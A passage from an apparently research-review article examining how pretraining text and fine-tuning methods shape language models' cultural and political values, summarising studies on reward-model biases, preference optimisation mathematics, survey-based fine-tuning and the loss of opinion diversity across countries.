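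Models from China offer a partial test of whether a developer's home language and culture make a difference. In the study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen showed the same general pattern as the American and European models. Liu and colleagues measured how well eight models estimated Chinese opinion when asked in Chinese with no country named. GPT-5 scored 0.860 and GPT-4 0.853, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 at 0.850, DeepSeek-V3 at 0.847 and Qwen2.5 at 0.844. The differences are tiny and give no sign of an advantage for the Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, at 0.897, on American opinion when asked in English.

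Politics may be an exception. According to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, Buyl and colleagues found that Western models favoured Western values more than Chinese models did when assessing political figures, and that asking in Chinese produced more favourable assessments of figures who support Chinese values. Developers have obvious reasons to pay attention to such answers, so this pattern could come from their decisions as well as from the training text.

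A model's country of origin is weak evidence of what text it learned from. A Chinese company can train on a lot of English web text, and developers anywhere can fine-tune on answers or ratings from another company's model. UltraFeedback, for example, consists of ratings by AI. Similarly, if developers build a model for Arabic, Indian, African or South-East Asian languages by adding regional text to an existing English-heavy model, a survey of the result measures how far the added text changed the original model's values. Only a model trained from scratch on one region's writing, and fine-tuned without another model's answers, would show what values that writing produces by itself.

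## How much of what pretraining taught survives fine-tuning?

Nearly all users of language models talk to fine-tuned ones, so a base model's leanings reach them only if those leanings survive supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Some experiments suggest that they do, while others suggest that fine-tuning largely sets a model's values. The mathematics of preference optimisation shows how both can happen.

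### What a reward can change

In the classic version of preference optimisation, developers first train a reward model, which learns from comparisons of answers to score how good an answer is. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty discourages it from moving far from where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for a model that strikes the best balance between the two:

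*p*(new) = *p*(base) · exp(*β* · *r*) / *Z*

Here *r* is the reward for an answer, *β* sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and *Z* scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. (Some papers attach *β* to the penalty instead, so a high value there keeps the model closer to its starting point.)

Suppose a base model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, so the odds of A are 4 to 1. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes *Z*:

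odds(new) = odds(base) · exp(*β* · (*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

With *β* = 2, fine-tuning has these effects:

| Rewards | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|
| A is ahead by 0.5 | 92% |
| Equal | 80% |
| B is ahead by 0.5 | 60% |
| B is ahead by 0.69 | 50% |
| B is ahead by 2 | 7% |

The two answers become equally likely only when B's advantage reaches ln 4 / *β*, which is 0.69 here. Raters who see no difference between the answers leave the base model's lean towards A unchanged, and raters who slightly favour A strengthen it. Raters who slightly favour B may still leave A ahead, by 60 to 40. A survey that recorded only the model's most likely answer would miss this drop in A's lead, but would show a complete reversal when A fell from 51% to 49%.

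The formula applies to each prompt separately, so rewards for answers about recipes don't enter the calculation for a question about divorce. In practice, rewards on one topic somewhat affect answers on others, because the same parameters produce every answer and real training only approximates the best balance.

"Base" in this formula means the model at the start of preference optimisation, which has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. That earlier stage normally has no penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. Developers continue next-token training on example answers, and with enough examples on a topic, the model's mix of answers approaches the mix in the examples, whatever it was before. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning erases more of what pretraining taught than preference optimisation does.

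### Reward models have leanings of their own

Pretraining can also influence the rewards, because developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model on comparisons. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to 54 prompts. Half the prompts were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked about the worst thing. They compared the scores of 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency, the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills"), or communion, the keeping of relationships ("love", "friends").

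The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive prompts than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. The difference is relative, because the Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged between three and four communion words and just over two agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

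Before anyone trained a reward model on them, the pretrained versions of a small Llama and a small Gemma already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion nouns. Christian and colleagues also used the reward formula in reverse to find the reward that would turn one model into the other. Up to a constant, this reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a word. They weighted this ratio by how often the models would use the word, and compared fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models of many sizes. In all 21 pairings, "freedom" was more characteristic of Llama and "love" of Gemma, and the difference generally grew with model size.

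The researchers tested whether more human feedback would close the gap by training their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, with identical settings and comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and needed roughly 100,000 to shrink the gap substantially.

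The gap persisted in two other cases. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team used a method designed to preserve the original model's language abilities, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

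This is good evidence that pretraining can influence the scores that later steer a model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of internet history. Meta and Google had access to much the same web, so the history of who came online can't easily explain why one company's models favour "freedom" and the other's "love". The cause is more likely to be something the companies did differently, such as how they selected text. One-word answers are also very different from considered judgements about divorce or immigration.

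### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Another way to compare the two stages is to swap two models' fine-tuning data and see whether their behaviour follows the data or the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. One is the framing effect, where a treatment with a "90% survival rate" seems better than one with a "10% mortality rate".

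Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. This also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets. But fine-tuning did affect belief bias, in which a conclusion's plausibility distorts a judgement of its logic. OLMo's score for one kind of belief bias fell from 0.04 to −0.32 with its original fine-tuning, while T5's rose from −0.03 to 0.50.

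Cognitive biases aren't values, although the 32 in the study include stereotyping and favouring one's own group. The two base models differ in design as well as training text, so the study shows that something about the base model persists, but not that the training text is responsible. In the main experiment, the researchers used a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which might make the biases more likely to persist. The Llama and Mistral versions were fully fine-tuned, so this probably doesn't explain the whole result.

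### Political text and political answers

If a corpus's opinions survive in the finished model, the model's opinions should resemble them. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the two for three open models with published training data. They sampled English documents from each dataset and used other language models to label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They then measured the stances of the documents and the three models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment.

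To find a model's stances, the researchers asked it to agree or disagree with 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Each statement appeared in 72 versions, and they sampled 30 answers to each version. They calculated the documents' stance on an issue as (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents in support and *O* the number opposed.

| Dataset | Use | Political documents | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with model's stances |
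|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 6.2% | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 4.5% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 6.0% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining, OLMo 3 | 4.9% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 2.6% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference optimisation, OLMo 3 | 2.3% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The average correlation was 0.88. Only Pythia's wasn't statistically significant, probably because the model gave many unusable answers. Ceron and colleagues stress that these correlations don't prove the data caused the stances. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's stances would probably match OLMo's corpus nearly as well as its own. The fine-tuning datasets lean the same way as the pretraining corpora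 on every issue, so a high correlation can't show which stage produced a stance.

Following one model through training gives better evidence of persistence. OLMo 3's stances leaned the same way before and after fine-tuning, and mainly grew stronger. Fine-tuning therefore didn't create this model's political lean. It could well have amplified it, though, because the fine-tuning data contains less political text than the pretraining corpora but that text is much more one-sided.

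Unequal internet access probably didn't produce the leftward lean in the corpora. Among the Americans who answered Pew's panel online, conservatives slightly outnumbered liberals before weighting, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus here. "Left-leaning" and "liberal" aren't the same category, and an American survey can't represent everyone who writes in English. Still, a difference this large is more likely to come from who writes about politics and what developers collect than from who has internet access. The labelling programs probably didn't create the imbalance either, because in tests on news articles and training documents they missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones.

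### When fine-tuning sets the stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' stances changed during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, while Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that a language model generated. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o labelled the free-form answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

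Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early. For the smaller Llama model, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts matched the stances in the datasets, though neither dataset's makers had set out to teach a view on immigration. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

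Preference optimisation with two standard datasets then changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style or length but took similar positions. The rewards for opposing stances in the formula were therefore nearly equal.

They somewhat understate these changes by calling them minimal. With the UltraFeedback dataset, PPO, which uses a separate reward model, raised support on climate change by 20 points, and SimPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, raised it by 27. The changes on abortion and immigration were smaller. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, no stance on these three topics moved by more than 13 points.

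To test the effect of a clear preference, the researchers generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When they marked the supportive answer as better, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO had no effect. When they marked the opposing answer as better, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which didn't become its main stance. This fits the formula, in which an answer with a low starting probability needs a large reward to overtake the others.

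Bhatia and colleagues focused on post-training and left separating the two stages to later work, so the study doesn't show that pretraining is irrelevant. The fine-tuning answers also depended indirectly on the web, since other language models had written them. Training on WildChat replaces some of what a model learned from its own corpus with patterns from ChatGPT's answers, and ChatGPT had its own corpus and post-training.

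### How much disagreement remains?

Fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of opinions a model expresses. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B from the base model through the three fine-tuning stages of Tulu 3, an open assistant built on it. At each stage, the model had to predict how individual World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries had answered six questions, given about sixty words on each person's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook. Ziaei compared the spread of the predictions with the spread of the real answers:

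spread ratio = standard deviation of predictions / standard deviation of people's answers

A ratio of 1 means the model's simulated people disagree as much as real people do. The table gives separate results for five WEIRD countries (Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States) and seven others, including China, Brazil and Nigeria.

| Stage | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
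|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed half of the overall spread, while the share of correct predictions rose by less than a percentage point. The later stages restored little of the spread. The gap between the two groups of countries did not exist before fine-tuning, so it did not come directly from the base model's answers. One possible cause is that the model had read less about the other countries, so it had little but a stereotype to give once fine-tuning favoured a single confident answer. However, Ziaei didn't measure how much text there was about each country.

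The base model's wide spread of answers may partly be noise, since its simulated people disagreed more than real people do. But its answers weren't random. It predicted 50.3% of answers correctly, compared with 52.6% for always choosing each question's most common answer, and its overall distributions were closer to the real ones than any fine-tuned model's were. The gap between countries appeared in most fine-tuned models from other developers but hardly at all in a small Qwen model.

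The most extreme result came from a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. GPT-4o answered "never" for every respondent in every country, while Kenyans averaged 3.4 on a scale where 1 means never justifiable. A developer might well want an assistant to give that answer, but it is a wrong prediction of what Kenyans told interviewers, and it makes Kenya look more like the West than it is.

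### Which countries' opinions gain?

An older study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), compared how closely models matched people in particular countries before and after fine-tuning. It tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows how much more closely Llama 2 matched Americans than people in three other countries, in percentage points of similarity. A negative number means it matched the other country better.

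| Compared with | Base model | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models changed in similar ways, while the match with Germans and Australians remained about as close as the match with Americans. Some of the Western lean in these assistants therefore came from fine-tuning. The base models' better match with Nigeria is less informative than it looks, because the similarity measure gives higher scores to models that spread their answers evenly, as the earlier coin-toss example showed, and base models often do that. A base model could match a country well just because people there are divided.

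Only one of the four chat models, Llama 2 Chat, had learned from human comparisons, so American raters could have directly influenced only that one. GPT-4 had done the rating for the other three, and any American preference in its ratings would reflect some mixture of web text and OpenAI's decisions.

The same paper describes a reward model whose preferences among countries did not carry over to the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling, an open reward model, score answers naming 181 countries. Its ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions of countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet the language model trained with those rewards ranked countries much like the Mistral base model it came from, and its ranking had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues think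 few of the training prompts involved opinions about countries. If so, the reward model's preferences among countries had little effect on training, and the base model's stayed largely in place.

Fine-tuning doesn't move all models in one direction either. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models dilemmas in which a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference, such as whether to wait for the host before eating in India or start while the food is hot. Compared with their base versions, the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models sided with personal preference more often, while the fine-tuned DeepSeek and Mistral models sided with custom more often, with Mistral changing the most. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't always teach Western individualism and that each developer's data and goals matter. However, base models often answer forced choices erratically,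 so the starting points are uncertain.

### How can both sets of results be true?

Some of these studies test whether fine-tuning changes a model, and others test whether two models still differ after the same fine-tuning. Both can be true. Suppose one base model gives answer A 80% of the time and another gives it 60%, and both are fine-tuned with a reward that favours B by 0.5, with *β* = 2. The first falls to 60% and the second to 36%. Fine-tuning has moved each model by at least 20 points, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 24.

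The formula multiplies both models' odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. A strong enough reward can still make the difference hard to detect. If B's reward is 2.5 higher than A's, the two models give A 2.6% and 1.0% of the time, a gap few surveys would detect. Supervised fine-tuning can close the gap more directly by teaching both models to copy the same answers.

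The subject of the training examples matters too. WildChat and Alpaca contained many texts about immigration, and the models' stances on immigration came to match those texts. Few of Starling's training prompts seem to have been about opinions of countries, and Starling kept its base model's ranking of them. This could also explain why cognitive biases matched the base model's in the swapping experiment, since instruction data seldom includes examples of how to react to a survival rate. The explanation fits the results, but no single study has tested it by varying how much of the fine-tuning data deals with a topic and measuring how much of the base model's view remains.

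### How much fine-tuning data deals with culture?

If fine-tuning mainly changes a model's views on the topics it covers, its effect on cultural values depends on how much cultural material the fine-tuning data contains. As described earlier, Sahu and colleagues found much less of this material in fine-tuning data than in pretraining text.

The drop also appears within subjects, so the large share of mathematics in fine-tuning data can't fully explain it. The share with cultural content fell from 88% in the pretraining sample to 49% in the supervised fine-tuning data in the humanities and arts, and from 87% to 39% in the social sciences. Like the overall figures, these probably exaggerate the drop, because the fine-tuning labels cover only users' prompts.

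Real conversations are a fairer comparison, because Sahu and colleagues labelled only what users wrote there too. About 24% of a large collection of people's exchanges with chatbots had cultural content, twice the 12% in the supervised fine-tuning data. Users therefore seem to raise cultural matters more often than developers train for them. But the labels are rough. Human annotators agreed only weakly to moderately about what counts as cultural, and the labelling model did no better.

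Sahu and colleagues see the shortage as a threat to what models learned about culture in pretraining, because later training on other subjects can make a model forget it. The reward formula suggests the opposite risk. On subjects that fine-tuning doesn't address, the base model's default judgements stay in place, including any it took from an unrepresentative web. The paper didn't measure how much cultural knowledge fine-tuning overwrites, so it can't show which of these happens. Even 12% amounts to about 180,000 of the 1.5 million examples the researchers labelled, easily enough to change a model's views if the examples leaned one way.

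### The missing experiment

To test the historical argument directly, researchers would have to pretrain models on text from different places or periods, fine-tune them identically and compare their values. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Itzhak and colleagues considered a version for cognitive biases, with one model pretrained on several corpora, but rejected it as "costly and unrealistic".

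Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used a design that needed less compute. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo model with a billion parameters and ended each copy's pretraining with a different 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount it had already been trained on. The six datasets were general web text, filtered web pages, text about handling harmful requests, writing about norms and values, mathematics, and synthetic educational text. All six copies then had the same fine-tuning.

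After supervised fine-tuning, the copies were nearly indistinguishable in ability and in how often they refused harmful requests. Preference optimisation then lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the copy trained on general web text and by 24 in the copy trained on safety text. The other four copies gained little or no such protection. A difference from pretraining can be invisible after one stage of fine-tuning and reappear in the next, so a test straight after supervised fine-tuning can't prove that pretraining's influence is gone.

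Safety text also had to come at the end of pretraining to protect the model, and its effect almost disappeared when that final portion was tiny compared with the earlier text. If values behave similarly, a corpus's overall mix of countries will be an imperfect guide to each country's influence, since developers often save selected text for last. But refusing harmful requests is a narrow behaviour that the supervised fine-tuning taught directly, and values such as views on divorce may not follow the same pattern.

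Researchers could fill the final portion with text from different countries, or from 2005 and 2025, and ask the copies World Values Survey questions after each stage of fine-tuning. Some models that could be used to compare dates already exist. Luo and colleagues report that several groups have trained series of models with annual cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, mainly to keep hindsight out of financial forecasts, and that another group has trained models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

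Fine-tuning would be the hard part of such a test. Luo and colleagues warn that modern example answers bring modern language and attitudes into a historical model, so they built their answers from old documents. But they still used Claude to write the instructions for their first 1,000 examples. A comparison across dates would need one set of fine-tuning examples that trains every model to answer questions without also influencing its opinions.

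## Can the skew be corrected after pretraining?

Pretraining a model again on different text is the most expensive way to change its values, so most researchers have tried cheaper methods. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with the cheapest one that works, which is a prompt for values that shift easily and fine-tuning for those that don't.

### Naming a country in the prompt

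Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched most countries better when the prompt named them, but matched some, such as Finland, much worse. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared several ways of mentioning a country to newer models. It first asked each question in English with no country named, and measured how far the model's answer was from the real answers of a country's people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much of that distance each kind of prompt removed, with Egypt as the example. A negative number means the model's answer moved further away.

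| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Egypt" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best with three of the four models, and as well as role-play with Claude. The models started at a distance of 0.31 to 0.37, and even the best results reduced it by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable because a model gave one answer where a population gives many. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, even the closer answer, yes, is 0.4 away.

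The prompt closest to ordinary use, in which a user mentions where they are from, had little effect. The researchers point out that it isn't obvious whether a model should change its answer for that user.

The gains were largest on religion and much smaller on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4, for example, missed the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report. Naming Britain, Canada or the United States moved Qwen's predictions away from those countries' real answers, while Jordan was the best case for three of the four models. The models seem to have learned the large, well-known contrasts between countries better than the small ones. Small models built for Arabic, Hindi and Russian speakers predicted their own countries' answers less well than GPT-5.4 and Gemini did.

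The main objection to this remedy is that exaggerating the contrast between groups produces stereotypes. The caricatured Russian answers that Durmus and colleagues got were an extreme case. Wang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that models used in place of people misportray the groups they imitate. A developer could add each user's country to the prompt automatically, but the model would then treat a secular Egyptian as a typical Egyptian.

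### Is the knowledge there to be drawn out?

A prompt can only draw out what a model has learned. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested how much three open models know about customs in 75 countries. They built 9,261 everyday situations from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which by custom the host should open later. The models gave open-ended advice, and two other models judged whether it fitted the custom.

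When the prompt named no country, 40–52% of the models' advice fitted. Naming the country raised this to 58–75% and cut the advantage of five English-speaking countries over the rest from 22–26 points to 7–9 points. Much of the Anglophone lean in the advice therefore came from default assumptions, and the models had enough information about other countries to correct it when prompted. They did better still when choosing between two options, picking the right one 76–87% of the time, so multiple-choice tests overstate how well a model will advise someone.

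The researchers also looked at each model's internal state, the set of numbers it has computed just before it starts to answer. Naming the United States changed this state less than naming any other country, which suggests that the models process a question that names no country much as if it were about Americans. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it improved the advice, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

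A false claim in the prompt easily overrides this knowledge. Llama often gave the right advice from the country's name alone, but when Arif and colleagues added a false claim, for example that Indonesians open presents immediately, it kept to that advice in only 26% of those cases. When they blocked the model from reading the claim in four of its 32 layers, the successive steps of its calculation, the figure rose to 66%. Llama could evidently still produce the right answer but followed the prompt instead. Blocking the claim helped little in cases where Llama had been wrong from the start.

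When the prompt named the country and accurately described the custom, more than 92% of the advice from each of the three models was fitting. Describing local customs therefore works much better than naming the country alone, but the description has to be accurate. When the prompt attributed a false claim to a guide to local customs, no more than 8% of the advice was right. Customs about presents are also simpler than views on divorce, and the Cultural Atlas is a public website in English, so the models' pretraining data may have included it.

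### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If prompts don't draw out enough of a population's views, a developer can train the model on that population's survey answers. Li and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential attempt, CultureLLM, by fine-tuning models on World Values Survey answers and on reworded versions of the questions. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, retested the method by training a separate small add-on to a model for each of ten cultures. They then had each version judge whether texts from every culture's test sets were offensive.

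In Llama, the researchers found no pattern of add-ons doing best on texts from their own culture, such as the Korean add-on on Korean texts. Such a pattern would be expected if the add-ons had taught the model about particular cultures. Average scores rose from 23.8 to 27.2 for the base model but fell from 30.0 to 28.0 for the version already fine-tuned as an assistant. Both versions gave fewer unusable replies after the training, so some of the base model's gain probably came from learning to answer in the right format. The training also lowered the assistant's average score on an unrelated test of factual knowledge from 45.4 to 42.8.

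Adding short stories about social norms to the survey answers made each add-on suit its own culture better. The score for this, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.76 to 0.89 in Llama, but by only 0.02 in Gemma and Qwen. Adding Wikipedia articles instead lowered the score slightly in two of the three models. Judging offensive language is also an indirect test of values, since a model could learn which words Koreans find insulting without learning what they think about marriage.

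In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on survey answers from 14 countries, then had the models answer as particular people, such as a Chinese woman who works as a teacher. The match with real people's answers improved in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the simulated people became much more alike. On a measure of how much answers differ between people from different countries, real respondents score 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before the training and below 11 after it.

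For example, when asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the real respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models gave a safe middle answer, "do not trust very much", every time. Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data didn't prevent this uniformity, so an excess of their answers can't be the main cause.

Zhang and colleagues compared people from different countries, while Ziaei measured disagreement within countries and found a similar loss. Further training on 100,000 World Values Survey answers raised the accuracy of Tulu 3, the open assistant described earlier, from 49.7% to 57.9% on questions it had not seen. The spread of its answers fell from 64% of the real spread to 50%. The loss was very uneven:

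| Country | Share of the real spread that remained |
|---|---|
| Britain | 87% |
| United States | 73% |
| China | 60% |
| Kenya | 25% |
| Ethiopia | 16% |
| Nigeria | 11% |

Judging models by accuracy can favor one that leaves out minority views. Suppose 60% of a country chooses one answer, 30% another and 10% a third. A model that always gives the most common answer is right 60% of the time. A model that gives the three answers in their real proportions, without knowing who holds which view, is right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time.

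Adding randomness to the model's choices doesn't undo this. When Ziaei had Tulu draw each answer according to its probabilities instead of taking the most likely one, only 3.7% of the answers changed. The probabilities had therefore become concentrated. In a separate test, sending one question in twenty to a smaller model without the survey training raised Nigeria's spread from 13% to 36%. But that model was right only 39% of the time, so some of the added variety is probably error.

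Arif and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on good advice about customs in 67 countries. The models' advice improved by 4 to 12 points, but they became even more likely to accept false claims about a culture. Adding examples in which the model corrects a false claim solved that problem, including for countries outside the training data, but made the models slightly less likely to accept true claims. Under every method, less than 79% of the advice was fitting when the models were given only the country's name.

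### Rebalancing the opinions in fine-tuning data

A developer may only want to stop a model favouring one group, without making it imitate any other. An obvious method is to fine-tune it on equal numbers of examples from each side. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested when this works.

They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans or people with more and less education. For each pair of groups they made eleven sets of training examples. In one, every answer came from the first group, in the next 90% did, and so on down to none. They fine-tuned three base models on these sets and counted how often each model's answers agreed with either group:

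agreement with group 1 = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of answers that match each group's majority, so 0.5 means that the model favours neither.

All the models began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and some then went through DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model produces several answers to a question and learns from the differences between their rewards. On rewordings of the training questions, every method exaggerated the imbalance in the data, so a set with 70% Democratic answers produced a model that agreed with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions that the training didn't cover, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but less strongly.

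To test whether further training could remove a preference, the researchers made eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. They then trained each version further on every possible mixture.

| Training | Exaggeration of an imbalance | Removal of an existing preference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT again | Strong (after one round) | A roughly even mixture restored balance from every starting point |
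| SFT, then DPO | Strong | An even mixture left most of the preference in place; strong preferences needed a clear majority of opposing answers |
| SFT, then GRPO | Weak | Similar to DPO, except for the most extreme preferences |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | Weakest | No mixture restored balance from some starting points |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | Strong | No mixture restored balance from some starting points |

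The DPO result matches what the reward formula predicts when both answers earn equal rewards. GRPO probably fails for another reason. If a model gives the same answer every time, all its attempts earn the same reward and it has nothing to learn from.

Preferences that later training has reversed can also be easier to flip back. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the opposing group's answers. Among models that had gone through three stages of training, this flipped 62% to 83% of the answers where a later stage had reversed the first preference, but only 25% to 28% where all the stages had agreed. Preferences also spread when smaller models learned from a trained model's answers to maths and general knowledge questions. The data contained no opinions, but the smaller models picked up some of the trained model's political and religious leanings. A developer who fine-tunes on another model's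 answers may therefore import some of its values too.

The researchers removed only preferences that fine-tuning had created, so these results don't show that fine-tuning can remove a preference from pretraining. They couldn't measure the base models' own preferences because those models chose whichever option came first at least 95% of the time. The removal experiment also used questions that closely resembled the training examples, and its main results come from one model and one political divide. A preference learned from billions of pages on thousands of subjects may be harder to remove than one learned from a few hundred questions.

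### Keeping other viewpoints available

A skew in a model's default answers matters less if users can easily get another viewpoint by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that one-sided fine-tuning can take away that ability. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama and Gemma to prefer one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out.

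Before the training, the models could take either side when told to. As training continued, they increasingly gave the favoured answer whichever side the prompt asked for. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ability to take either side lasted longer when the models answered in their own words, but it still declined.

The models failed mostly because they could no longer tell which answer belonged to which side, not because they refused. Dierking and colleagues took versions of Llama that had almost completely lost the ability to take either side when asked, and trained them to label the two answers correctly. Both abilities recovered to above 90%, while the default answers largely stayed the same. The labelling questions closely resembled the ones that asked the model to take a side, so the recovery may partly reflect practice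 with the format. If the result holds more widely, a developer could keep a chosen default while still letting users ask for other viewpoints.

The researchers also propose a way to control the default itself. A developer chooses how often each viewpoint should appear, and the training then balances three things: a high reward, a small departure from the original model and a small departure from the chosen mix. In the best solution, each viewpoint's share is proportional to

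(share after ordinary reward training)^(1 − *α*) × (chosen share)^*α*

where *α* is between 0 and 1 and rises with the weight on the chosen mix. Suppose ordinary training would leave one viewpoint with 98% of the answers and the developer wants an even split. With *α* = 0.5 the favoured viewpoint gets 87.5%, and with *α* = 0.9 it gets 60%. Within each viewpoint, the model still prefers the answers with higher rewards.

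One model identifies which prompts involve the disagreement, and another rates the viewpoint of each answer. In a preliminary test with two set-ups, the method moved the mix of answers closer to the target while still raising the reward for a different value. But it measures the mix across all relevant prompts combined, so a model could meet an even target by giving individualist answers to every question about work and collectivist answers to every question about family. The method also requires someone to choose the target mix.

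### Who supplies the feedback?

Another approach is to widen the group of people who rate a model's answers. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Community Alignment, a later dataset from researchers at Meta, contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries.

Diverse raters can't help if the answers they compare all take the same position. Suppose someone asks whether to marry against their parents' wishes, and both answers advise them to follow their heart. A rater who would side with the parents can choose only the better-written answer. Bhatia and colleagues found this problem in standard preference data, and Community Alignment tries to avoid it by having models write deliberately different answers.

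When ratings are pooled, reward training can also turn a small majority into near-unanimity. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, a standard reward model scores it about 0.41 higher than answer B. With a *β* of 10 in the reward formula, a model that previously gave the two answers equally often would then give answer A 98% of the time. Better representation among raters therefore changes which answer the model favors, but doesn't by itself keep the minority's view in the model's answers.

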